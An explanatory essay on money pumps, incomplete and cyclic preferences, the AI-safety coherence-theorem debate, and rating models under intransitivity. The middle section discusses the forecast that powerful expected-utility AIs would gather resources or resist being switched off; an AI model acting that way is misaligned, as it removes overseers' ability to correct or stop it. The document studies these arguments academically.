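Suppose the person torn between a Fabergé egg (A) and a wedding album (B) already has the egg. She would still be torn if keeping the egg cost her a dollar (A−), though she prefers A to A−. A dealer offers to swap her egg for the album, and then to give the egg back in return for the album and a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both and pay a dollar for the egg she started with.

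But she doesn't have to accept both swaps. If she stops after the first, she has the album, the dealer has the egg, and neither has exploited the other.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who devised the example of the egg and the album, suggests she could stay safe with a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has traded the egg for the album, she won't trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. She has no preference between those two, so refusing the trade doesn't go against any of her preferences.

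Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for incomplete preferences. He also argues that it never requires her to act against a preference, provided that she knows what offers are coming, can predict her own choices, and has transitive strict preferences. If it did, she would have to reject X because she had turned down something better, W, and take Y although she preferred X to Y. Since W ≻ X ≻ Y, she would also prefer W to Y by transitivity. Everything still available would then be worse than W, and she would have foreseen this and taken W.

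The same policy would not let Mr. S. act on all his preferences. In the Upfront Money Pump, he would refuse A−, then B because he likes it less than A−, and then C because he likes it less than B. He would keep A without paying, but only by refusing C at the last offer, even though he prefers C to A. So the policy can help someone with gaps in their preferences, but it doesn't defend cyclic preferences in the same way.

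### Being too careful

Gustafsson agrees that the two-step pump fails. On his view, though, the owner of the egg should avoid the loss by refusing the first swap, even if she would have stopped there. He argues as follows:

1. Making both swaps is irrational.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the beliefs and preferences behind it are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second swap isn't irrational. By then she can get only the album or the egg minus a dollar, and she prefers neither to the other.
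4. So if she makes both swaps, the first is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So the first swap is irrational even if she doesn't make the second.

This supports a precautionary rule that she should not pass up an option if she might then choose something worse and could not get anything she prefers to it. But an agent who follows this rule is open to another pump. Let A−− be the egg minus two dollars and B− the album minus one dollar, and suppose that these charges don't remove any of her preference gaps. The dealer makes four offers and stops as soon as she accepts one. If she refuses them all, she keeps the egg.

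| Offer | She ends up with, if she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B− (last) | B− | A | Either |
| B | B | A or B− | Accept, since B− is worse than B and she doesn't prefer A to B |
| A−− | A−− | B | Either |
| A− (first) | A− | A−− or B | Accept, since A−− is worse than A− and she doesn't prefer B to A− |

So she pays a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free.

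If she follows Thornley's policy, she escapes this pump too. She knows that after turning down A− she would never take A−−, and that after turning down B she would never take B−. She can therefore refuse the first offer and end up with the egg or the album without paying.

Gustafsson replies that rationality doesn't require her to stick to such a policy. Before the last offer, her reason for not aiming at B− was that she could get B instead. Now she can't, and she doesn't prefer A to B−. So taking B− would not be irrational, and by his rule of precaution she should have avoided getting into that position.

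This shows at most that she may depart from the policy. To defend her preferences, she only needs to be able to follow it, and she may know that she will. Gustafsson says his argument for precaution applies even if she is certain of her later choices, but the argument seems least convincing in that case. Suppose A is an apple and B a banana. At the third offer, the rule requires her to take the banana because she might otherwise pick a slightly worse banana later, even though she could keep the apple.

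The rule also isn't obviously right if she can't predict her choice. Suppose refusing the banana would give her a 99.9% chance of the apple and a 0.1% chance of the slightly worse banana. If she can't compare an apple with a banana, she probably can't compare this gamble with a banana either. The rule sounds more plausible if we think of the fruits as equally good rather than incomparable, because even a small risk of the worse banana would then make refusing worse than accepting.

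The game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) recalls his view, then proves a theorem that represents incomplete preferences by a family of utility functions. For example, suppose one function gives the egg 10 and the album 8, another gives the egg 8 and the album 10, and both give a dollar 1. She prefers one option to another if both functions rank it higher. Both rank the egg above the egg minus a dollar, but they disagree about whether the egg minus a dollar (9 or 7) beats the album (8 or 10), so she does not rank those two.

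A participant in the online debate about Thornley's argument suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences that follows his policy would behave roughly as if it had picked one utility function at random and then maximised it. If so, the agent might be hard to distinguish from an ordinary expected-utility agent after its first few choices, though those first choices might be harder to predict.

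### The remaining axioms

Gustafsson defends independence with the case of someone who prefers A to B but prefers a gamble on B to the same gamble on A. She foresees that she would swap B for A if she won, so she pays in advance to fix the gamble on B. For continuity, he offers what he calls almost a money pump, in which someone pays a fixed amount for a change in her prospects that is almost certain to make no difference.

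He needs a weaker standard for continuity because some agents who violate that axiom can't be made to take a sure loss. One example is an agent who ranks gambles by their worst outcomes first, however small the probabilities. Such an agent can satisfy the other three axioms.

| Axiom | Main further assumptions in Gustafsson's argument | Someone who violates it without a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The rule of precaution | The woman torn between the egg and the album |
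| Transitivity | Completeness, and either that charges break indifference or the row-by-row principle | The drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump |
| Independence | Completeness, transitivity and another dominance principle | The person who takes a sure $1 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million |
| Continuity | The other three axioms, and a rule against losses that are almost certain | The person who won't accept any risk of death for a second candy bar |

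Any cycle violates transitivity, but removing it leaves these four disputes open. If the argument for completeness fails, the arguments in the other three rows lose a premise. Even an agent with complete and transitive preferences between outcomes may not maximise expected utility. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models, calls such preferences coherent and treats the expected utility property as something to test separately.

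### From pizza to powerful AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, illustrates the money pump with pizza toppings. Someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny for pineapple instead. He then accepts a free swap to onions and another to mushrooms. He ends up with the slice he was going to get anyway, but a penny poorer.

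Yudkowsky concludes that this person has done worse by his own standards and must have some better way to choose. Foresight would protect him from this version of the money pump, as it would Mr. S., because he would stop at pineapple, which is what he paid for. The argument therefore needs something like the Upfront Money Pump, but Yudkowsky's conclusion about this person could still be right.

Yudkowsky also believes that any sufficiently powerful AI will act to maximise expected utility. Thornley reconstructs the argument that people in AI safety give for this conclusion:

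1. According to certain theorems, agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent them as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

Thornley rejects the first premise after reviewing the theorems cited for it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey start from axioms about preferences and don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the premise, because it connects undominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

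Even an agent that has a utility for every result can avoid dominated options and still fail to maximise expected utility. In an example from the online debate, an agent that cares only about money can bet a dollar on either side of a coin and get back three dollars if it wins, or it can pass. Neither bet dominates passing, because each loses a dollar if the coin falls the other way. But if the probability of heads is p, the expected gain is 3p − 1 dollars from betting on heads and 2 − 3p dollars from betting on tails. These add up to one dollar, so at least one bet has an expected gain of 50 cents or more, whatever p is. An agent that passes is not maximising expected utility under any probabilities. Passing does become dominated if the agent can choose a side by tossing its own fair coin, since that gains 50 cents on average however the first coin falls. But this assumes that the agent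 judges its own coin tosses by their averages.

Yudkowsky answered Thornley by offering to supply the missing theorem. To establish transitivity, he would charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each trade around the cycle. To establish completeness, he would find options between which the agent has a preferential gap and swap them in whichever direction helped the money pump, since an agent with no preference wouldn't object. He could then apply the complete class theorem. He also challenged his critics to name a powerful system that steers the future, can't be seen as maximising expected utility, and still avoids dominated strategies.

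Thornley replied that an agent with gaps in its preferences could follow his policy and would refuse a swap that left it with something worse than it had turned down. That seems to answer Yudkowsky's argument for completeness, since an agent with no preference between two options doesn't have to trade them whenever someone asks. His reply doesn't provide the powerful system Yudkowsky wanted to see.

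Other critics said that Thornley defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the term for any result showing that an agent which avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some kind of consistency. Thornley did not object to this usage, but maintained that no theorem of the kind in his first premise exists. One critic partly agreed. He said that the classic results derive expected utility from properties that powerful agents don't obviously have, and that proving the result people wanted would first require a mathematical definition of "powerful agent". He hoped to start from the idea of an agent that pushes distant parts of the world into a small range of states.

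People still use the older form of the argument. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a coherence theorem that gives one reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility.

### Whether an incoherent agent would change

Even if ideally rational agents maximise expected utility, we would still need a reason to think that capable machines will become like them. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that there is pressure in that direction. By goal-directed behaviour she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

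But she has also asked whether incoherent agents have any more reason to become coherent than to become less so. The pizza eater has lost a penny, which looks bad to us, but he liked each change that led to the loss. Why should he reform because of the loss rather than congratulate himself on the improvements?

Her example is an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, so it seems to value both sums equally. If it has consistent prices for everything else, the inconsistency will spread to those things too, much as anything follows from a contradiction in logic. Such an agent could justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent.

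One answer is that the agent can infer "the whole series was fine" from "each swap was fine" only if its preferences are transitive, and they aren't. When it compares $2 with $1 directly, it presumably prefers $2. That gives it a reason to avoid the series of swaps, but not yet a reason to change its preferences, because it could refuse one of the trades instead.

*Math for AI safety* suggests that competition may over time select for agents that are well modelled as maximising an objective, even if nobody designed them that way, because agents with intransitive preferences end up poorer. This is plausible where agents with intransitive preferences often meet others who exploit them. But competition would also favour anything else that prevented the losses, such as following Thornley's policy, sticking to a plan or refusing to trade with strangers.

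Agents also have limited computing power, and *Math for AI safety* counts it as a serious drawback of the classical picture that they would have to maximise expected utility over an enormous number of possible courses of events. Ten possible actions at each of twenty steps already give 10²⁰ sequences to compare. Real systems will therefore be approximately coherent at best. The critic who wanted a theorem about powerful agents knew of no theorems about approximate coherence, but another participant sketched one. It applies to a policy if no single alternative beats it by more than a small amount in every circumstance. If the agent can also mix its options, such a policy comes within that amount of maximising expected utility.

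A system may also choose partly at random. One participant gave the example of an agent that takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β sets how strongly utility affects the choice. If two actions have expected utilities of 1 and 0, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99.3% of the time when β is 5. He thought this resembled language models that developers have trained on human ratings while keeping their answers varied. Such an agent has a utility function and no cyclic preferences, but it doesn't always choose the action with the highest expected utility.

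Developers may also not want agents with complete preferences. Thornley has proposed incomplete preferences as a way to make AI safer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends a similar view, and criticises the usual methods of collecting human preferences for forcing people to choose even between alternatives they can't compare. If developers manage to build capable agents with lasting gaps in their preferences, the forecast will be false of those agents, whether or not rationality requires completeness.

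### Whether the forecast rules anything out

Rohin Shah, whom Grace was answering, raised a different problem. Suppose an AI forever pays pennies to cycle through the same pizza toppings. It still maximises expected utility if we choose a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which the AI acts exactly as it does, and 0 to all others. A rock also maximises expected utility if we assign 1 to the histories in which it lies still.

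We can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function over histories, much as we could make anyone's choices transitive by giving the options new names. If we forecast only that advanced AI will maximise some such function, nothing an AI did could show the forecast to be false. We also could not infer from it that an AI will gather resources or resist being switched off, the predictions that made people worry about expected-utility agents.

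Defenders of coherence arguments reply that we should fix the objectives before looking at the behaviour. The pizza eater does badly if we measure him by money and final slices, even though we can invent another objective by which he does well. They add that a powerful agent is presumably one that affects the distant future, and that it must care at least partly about how the future turns out. Such an agent would do worse by its own objectives if it wasted resources on a circle of trades.

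This makes the forecast informative, but only by assuming that the AI has goals about the state of the world beyond its immediate actions. Coherence doesn't imply that it has such goals. An AI that cares only about carrying out each trade as instructed can pay a penny at every step of the cycle without losing anything it wanted to keep.

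## How should a rating system treat players who beat one another in a circle?

A rating system gives each player a single number, just as a utility function does for each option. When players beat one another in a circle, no set of ratings can place every winner above the player they beat. This doesn't mean that anyone is irrational, since even a bettor who backs the favourite in every match has consistent preferences. The problem is that a single number per player leaves out information, so we need to know how much is missing and what it would take to include it.

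### One score per player

The standard model for results between pairs is the Bradley–Terry model. Each player i has a score r_i, and the chance that i beats j is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

The log-odds that player i beats player j, ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)), equal i's score minus j's. Players with equal scores each win half the time. A player who is 0.85 ahead wins 70% of the time, and one who is 1.69 ahead wins 84%.

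Differences add up, so A's chance against B and B's chance against C completely determine A's chance against C. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, give the formula:

p_AC = p_AB · p_BC / (1 + 2 · p_AB · p_BC − p_AB − p_BC).

If the first two chances are both 0.7, the third has to be 0.49/0.58, or 84%.

This is much stricter than ruling out circles. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) sets out three milder conditions that statisticians use. Suppose A has at least an even chance of beating B, and B has at least an even chance of beating C.

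- Weak stochastic transitivity: A has at least an even chance against C.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: A's chance against C is at least the smaller of the other two.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: A's chance against C is at least the larger of the other two.

If A has a 70% chance of beating B, and B has a 70% chance of beating C, strong stochastic transitivity requires A's chance of beating C to be at least 70%. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition, but it allows only one value for that chance, about 84%.

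Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. (These are the bettor's odds with the circle reversed.) If every pair plays equally often, each player wins half of his matches. The best-fitting scores are equal, so the model gives each player a 0.5 chance of winning any match.

We can measure forecast error by log loss, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result. Lower is better. Equal scores forecast 0.5 for every match, which gives a log loss of ln 2 = 0.693. Forecasting with the true chances of 0.7 and 0.3 would give −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611. The equal scores correctly describe how well the players do overall, but they don't help forecast any particular match.

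The model does worse if it is fitted before A and C have played each other. Scores of 0.85, 0 and −0.85 then fit the other two pairings perfectly, and the model gives A an 84% chance of beating C when the true chance is 30%. If the two then play, the expected log loss on their match is 1.355, about twice that of a 50% forecast. We could not have detected this error from the earlier results, because the model fitted all of them.

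### How Elo ratings depend on the schedule

The Elo system, best known from chess, uses the same formula but adjusts the ratings after every match. If A plays B, A's new rating is

r_A + η(S − p_AB),

where S is 1 if A wins and 0 if he loses, p_AB is the forecast, and η sets the size of the steps. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. With η = 0.1 and a forecast of 0.7, A gains 0.03 points for a win and loses 0.07 for a defeat. If he really does win 70% of the time, his average change is 0.7 × 0.03 − 0.3 × 0.07 = 0, so the ratings have no tendency to drift.

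When the players form a circle, no set of ratings can achieve this balance in every pairing at once. In *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) call a set of ratings final if every player's expected change is zero when averaged over the opponents that player is likely to meet. For a fixed schedule, they prove that exactly one set of final ratings exists, provided that a chain of matches connects every player to every other. (Elo keeps the sum of the ratings constant, which fixes their overall level.) These ratings are also the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the results.

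They also prove that the final ratings depend on who plays whom, unless one score per player fits all the true log-odds. The table shows how large this effect can be for our three players, whose win chances are the same in every row.

| Schedule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | All equal |
| A–B twice as often as each other pair | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 | A, C, B |
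| Only A–B and B–C | 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | A, B, C |
| Only B–C and C–A | −0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | B, C, A |
| Only C–A and A–B | 0 | −0.85 | 0.85 | C, A, B |

Any of the three players can come first or last, depending on the schedule. Hamilton and colleagues prove the general result with schedules like those in the last three rows, in which only one chain of matches links any two players. The difference between two players' final ratings is then the sum of the log-odds along that chain. If the log-odds around some loop don't add up to zero, two chains between the same players have different sums, so the schedules that contain them produce different rating differences.

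When players beat one another in a circle, their ratings may not settle on each player's real strength even after many varied matches, though people commonly assume they will. More matches on the same lopsided schedule only bring the ratings closer to the values that schedule produces.

Elo's ratings keep moving because the steps never shrink. Hamilton and colleagues prove which point the ratings tend to move towards, but they could not show that the ratings settle into a stable long-run pattern of fluctuation, even when a model with one score per player is correct. Their proofs also assume a fixed schedule, whereas competitions often pair players with similar ratings, so the ratings and the schedule affect each other. Earlier work had found that ratings may never converge under such a system.

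### Splitting results into scores and a cycle

The Hodge decomposition splits the log-odds of each match into a part captured by giving each player a single score, and a cyclic part. A player's score is the average of his log-odds against everyone, counting zero against himself. The score part of a match is the difference between the two players' scores, and the cyclic part is whatever remains.

Suppose the log-odds are 1.0 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. The scores are:

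- A: (1.0 − 0.2)/3 = 0.27
- B: (−1.0 + 0.6)/3 = −0.13
- C: (−0.6 + 0.2)/3 = −0.13

| Match | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part | True win chance | Forecast from scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 73% | 60% |
| B over C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 65% | 50% |
| C over A | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 55% | 40% |

In every row, the score part and the cyclic part add up to the log-odds. Around the circle, the score parts add up to zero (0.4 + 0 − 0.4) because each is a difference between two players' scores. The cyclic parts instead add up to zero for each player. For example, A gains 0.6 against B and loses 0.6 against C, so the cyclic part doesn't make him better or worse overall.

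The two parts are also orthogonal, meaning that their row-by-row products add up to zero (0.4 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6). We can therefore divide the total squared log-odds, 1.0² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 1.40, between them. The scores account for 0.32 and the cycle accounts for 1.08, or about 77% of the total.

With three players, one number fully describes the cyclic part. With n players it takes (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 numbers, or 36 for ten players and 171 for twenty, while the scores take only n − 1. Measuring the cyclic part therefore requires many results from every pair. In simulations with just three players, Hamilton and colleagues needed more than a thousand games per pair to get their measure of intransitivity very close to its true value, though they got a rough indication much sooner.

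Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to wins and losses may not recover the score part, even if everyone plays everyone equally often. In our example, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.244 for A, −0.115 for B and −0.129 for C. B scores slightly higher than C, though their average log-odds are the same, because the model matches the players' average chances of winning, which aren't proportional to log-odds. The difference is tiny here, but it means that a Bradley–Terry score may be slightly affected by the cycle even under ideal conditions.

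### A poor fit without a circle

A cyclic part doesn't always produce a circle of wins. If it were 0.3 in our example instead of 0.6, the log-odds would be 0.7, 0.3 and −0.1, making A the favourite against both of the others and B the favourite against C. With three players, a circle appears only if the cyclic part is large enough to outweigh every score difference that opposes it. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) therefore use "cyclicality" for the component and "intransitivity" for an actual failure of the ranking.

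A rating system can fit badly even when no players beat one another in a circle. Hamilton and colleagues give an example with three players who can throw only rock or scissors, and who toss a coin if they throw the same thing. The first throws rock 90% of the time, the second 50% and the third 10%. Rock beats scissors, so players who throw rock more often are stronger. The first player beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 70% of the time, and the first beats the third 90% of the time. These probabilities satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity. But if we knew only the two 70% figures, the Bradley–Terry model would give the first player an 84% chance of beating the third, instead of 90%.

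*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes a class of cases in which the players have a consistent order but the usual one-score models fit poorly. A poor fit to the Bradley–Terry model therefore doesn't prove that players beat one another in a circle. The model's logistic curve may be the wrong way to turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning.

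### Models that keep the match-ups

According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, systematic circles can arise when the things we compare have several aspects and different aspects prevail in different comparisons. One natural response is to give each player more than one number. The blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims proposed in 2016, adds two lists of numbers to a player's score. One (the "blade") stands for his ways of attacking and the other (the "chest") for his weaknesses. In one version, the log-odds of i beating j are

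r_i − r_j + b_i · c_j − b_j · c_i.

The last two terms raise i's chances if his attack suits j's weaknesses better than the reverse.

One blade number and one chest number each are enough for our three players. A's blade number can be 0.83 and its chest number 0, with −0.42 and 0.72 for B, and −0.42 and −0.72 for C. For A against B, the extra terms are 0.83 × 0.72 − (−0.42) × 0 = 0.6. They are also 0.6 for B against C and for C against A. Together with the scores of 0.27, −0.13 and −0.13, they reproduce all three results. Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds terms of the same form to Elo ratings.

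With three players, we have used nine numbers to describe only three win chances. For larger groups, this approach can use fewer numbers than listing every win chance, if a few dimensions can describe many match-ups. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) relies on a similar idea, that a large table of win chances may have an approximately simple structure. It provides error guarantees and a method that can handle many players.

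Makhijani and Ugander's majority-vote model gives each player an odd number of skills, such as three. Chance affects the result on each skill, and the player who comes out ahead on most of them wins. May attributed the same rule to his students when they chose between marriage partners, and it can produce circles here for the same reason.

Spearing and colleagues add a correction to the log-odds for particular pairs of teams. They allow only a few sizes of correction and use the data to determine which pairs share one. They also group teams into a limited number of skill levels. Singh and Davidov keep one score per team and look for the smallest set of three-way cycles that, added to those scores, explains the results. Okahara and colleagues estimate the entire cyclic part but assume at the outset that most of it is close to zero, so only well-supported cycles remain large.

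For a league of 15 teams, the models need these numbers:

| Model | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 14 |
| Blade-chest, two dimensions | 56 |
| Majority vote, three skills | 42 |
| Clustered corrections | A few levels of skill and correction, plus the assignment of teams and pairs to them |
| Sparse cycles | 14, plus one for each cycle |
| Full Hodge model | 105, with most of the cyclic ones pulled towards zero |

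The last model has as many parameters as there are win probabilities, one for each of the 105 pairs of teams. Without shrinkage towards zero, it would fit every lucky result as a match-up effect.

### What the extra numbers gain in baseball

Spearing and colleagues tested four of these models on American League baseball from 2010 to 2018. Each season had 14 or 15 teams, and each team played every division rival about 20 times and every other team five to seven times. They fitted the models to a random 70% of each season's games, forecast the other 30%, and repeated this a hundred times. The first column below shows the results averaged over the nine seasons.

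| Model | Average log loss | Gain over a coin toss, 2015 | Gain over a coin toss, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | – | – |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.676 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
| Blade-chest | 0.672 | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| Majority vote | 0.671 | 0.009 | 0.051 |
| Clustered corrections | 0.646 | 0.034 | 0.073 |

The clustered model was best in every season, and its total gain over a coin toss was 2.8 times that of the Bradley–Terry model. Extra dimensions helped much less. In several seasons the blade-chest model's range of results extended below zero, so it sometimes forecast worse than a coin toss.

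The clustered model's advantage is surprisingly large. A perfect forecaster would get a log loss of about 0.646 if every game were a 65–35 contest, whereas the Bradley–Terry figure corresponds to about 59–41. The test left out home advantage. It also held out random games, so the models could use results from September to forecast games in May. The same gain on games played after the model was fitted would be more convincing.

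Still, the 2018 season shows what such a model can add. Baltimore ranked below Tampa Bay but won 11 of their 19 games. The Bradley–Terry model weighted those games heavily because there were so many, gave little weight to Tampa Bay's good record in its fewer games against Kansas City, and ranked Tampa Bay sixth. Spearing and colleagues instead ranked each team by its average chance of beating every other team, which moved Tampa Bay up to fifth. This is one way to correct for a lopsided schedule, but it requires an estimate for every pair, and the estimate for two teams that have never met rests entirely on the model's starting assumptions.

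### Cycles in football

Singh and Davidov applied their method to the 2022–23 season of the English Premier League. They didn't use wins and losses but differences in expected goals, a measure of how good each side's chances were. A model with one score per team fitted badly, and their method selected three cycles:

- Aston Villa, Brighton and West Ham
- Chelsea, Liverpool and Manchester United
- Leeds, Leicester and Manchester City

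Scores alone give Brighton an advantage of 0.64 expected goals over Aston Villa, but the first cycle adds 1.18 in Villa's favour, which makes Villa favourites by 0.54. The first two cycles produce real circles, in which each team is favoured over the next. The third doesn't, because Manchester City's lead over Leicester in the scores is 1.48, and the cyclic part of 1.07 only reduces it to 0.41.

Adding three parameters for cycles lowered the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters, from 1118.6 to 1101.4. But the criterion doesn't account for the three cycles having been selected from the 1,140 possible threesomes among 20 teams. Each pair of teams also met only twice, and the lasso, another standard selection method, found no cycles in the same data. The three cycles are better treated as guesses to check against later seasons.

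Singh and Davidov also calculated what a bettor could win from a bookmaker who priced every match by scores alone. A bettor who staked one unit on each match between teams in the same cycle would expect to gain 19.5 units over a round of the league, more than half of it from Leicester against Manchester City. This holds only if the fitted cycles are real. If they are flukes, the bookmaker's prices are right and the expected profit is zero.

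Their simulations show why it helps to select only a few cycles. In one, with 20 items and 30 comparisons per pair, the mean squared error was 6.6 for the model without cycles, which ignored a real cycle, and 6.3 for the model with every possible cycle, which fitted all the noise. Their selection method reduced the error to 0.72.

### Canaries and their mates

Okahara and colleagues applied their model to 10,693 contests among ten canaries, recorded in 1936 and 1937. With this much data, the cyclic part is hard to dismiss as noise. It made up 43% of the squared log-odds, and every plausible set of win chances the model produced contained a circle.

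The circles arose partly because males usually dominated females, but a female tended to dominate her own mate. In one circle, a female beat her mate, he beat another male, and that male beat her. Sex and mating together accounted for 82% of the score part but only 34% of the cyclic part, so they left most of the circular pattern unexplained.

Some of the circularity may come from changes over time. The observer noted that dominance between the sexes could reverse in the breeding season, and the model pools data from the whole period. If one bird is dominant in spring and another in autumn, the combined record can contain a circle that never existed on any single day.

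Okahara and colleagues also checked how often the models' 95% intervals contained the true log-odds in simulations with ten players and 20 games per pair. The rate was only 36% for the Bradley–Terry model, 67% for the clustered model, and 93% for the Hodge model without information about the players' traits. The clustered model took over ten minutes to run, and the Hodge model took just over a second. The data came from the researchers' own model, which gave that model an advantage. The computation it needs also rises steeply with the number of players, because the number of possible cyclic patterns grows with the square of that number.

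### When one number is enough

Even where circles exist, modelling them may hardly improve forecasts. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared one-score and multidimensional models on five datasets, including food preferences, joke ratings, an election and a video game. The paper's own multidimensional model picked the right winner more often than the one-score Bradley–Terry model in all five, but by at most 0.3 percentage points, which was within the reported spread. For the video game, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 53.6%.

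Part of the reason is that accuracy gives little weight to pairings that rarely occur. In a made-up example from Duan and colleagues, a one-score model picks the wrong favourite in two of eight pairings, but this lowers its accuracy by only two percentage points because those pairs rarely meet. The errors would matter more than this small drop suggests to someone who has to bet on one of those pairings.

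Many apparent circles may also be due to small samples. Duan and colleagues counted circles in two sets of sushi preferences. Circles were common in the set with 100 kinds of sushi and about five comparisons per pair, but there were none in the set with ten kinds and over two thousand comparisons per pair. The two sets differ in other ways, but it still makes sense to test whether circles are more than noise before adding dimensions to a rating.

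A single rating is enough for some purposes, such as seeding a tournament or estimating how a player would do against an average opponent. It is best to base it on a player's average results against a stated group of opponents, each weighted equally, so that the ranking doesn't depend on how often particular players met. The rating still depends on who is in the group. If five more players with B's style joined our three, A's average would rise even though he had not improved.

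For a coach or bettor who knows the opponent, a table of each pair's win chances, with their uncertainties, is more useful than a ranking. Okahara and colleagues suggest two further summaries for cases where no full ranking exists. One puts players into blocks and ranks the blocks only if the evidence supports every comparison between them. The other is a diagram with an arrow from one player to another wherever the evidence for a direction is strong. For the canaries, at the strictest error level, the first method put all ten birds in one block and so gave no ranking. The diagram still showed many clear relationships, including those among the female, her mate and the other male.

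If the players are video game characters and the opponent can adapt to one's choices, the useful summary is an equilibrium mixture, the maximal lottery calculated from win chances. For the example with log-odds of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, the mixture picks A 34% of the time, B 12% and C 54%. C ties for the lowest score, but someone who wants to be safe against such an opponent should choose C more than half the time, because an opponent who expects A will choose C.

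## How can a real cycle be told from noise, and do people and language models have them?

Mr. S. gives the same answer whenever the department head offers him the same two jobs. Real people often don't, so a cycle of three choices may be the result of a mistake. Suppose someone always prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, but picks the wrong option one time in ten. She will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%, by making a mistake only on the last pair. She will produce the opposite cycle 0.9% of the time, by making mistakes only on the other two pairs. In total, she will produce a cycle 9% of the time, although her preferences are transitive.

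To tell cyclic preferences from random errors, researchers offer the same choices repeatedly and count how often each option is chosen. They disagree about which frequencies would prove a cycle, and this causes much of the disagreement about whether people, and now language models, have cyclic preferences.

### Three conditions on choice frequencies

The weak, moderate and strong forms of stochastic transitivity apply to choices as well as to matches. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. The weak form requires her to choose A over C at least 50% of the time, the moderate form at least 60%, and the strong form at least 90%.

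| How often she chooses A over C | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 70% | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 55% | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 40% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Her usual choices form a cycle only in the last row. In the second row she violates the strong form, but she still usually chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, which is a transitive ranking.

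People can easily break the strong form without being confused. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, describes someone who is indifferent between a trip to Rome and a trip to Paris, and chooses each half the time. She always takes Rome plus a dollar over Rome, but chooses Rome plus a dollar over Paris only half the time, because a dollar is too little to decide between the two trips. The strong form would require her to choose the trip to Rome plus a dollar over Paris every time.

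### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky used the weak form as his test. On his definition, a person prefers one option to another if she chooses it more than half the time, so a failure of the weak form is a cycle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, wanted to find out whether he could produce reliable cycles, not how common they were. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
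|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances as black sectors on a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. He expected some people to ignore those differences and take the bigger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, but to go by the chance of winning when they compared a with e. The employer with three job applicants, an example also in his paper, used the same shortcut.

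Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose first choices fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight broke the weak form, always in the expected direction, and by Tversky's calculation the violations were statistically significant for five.

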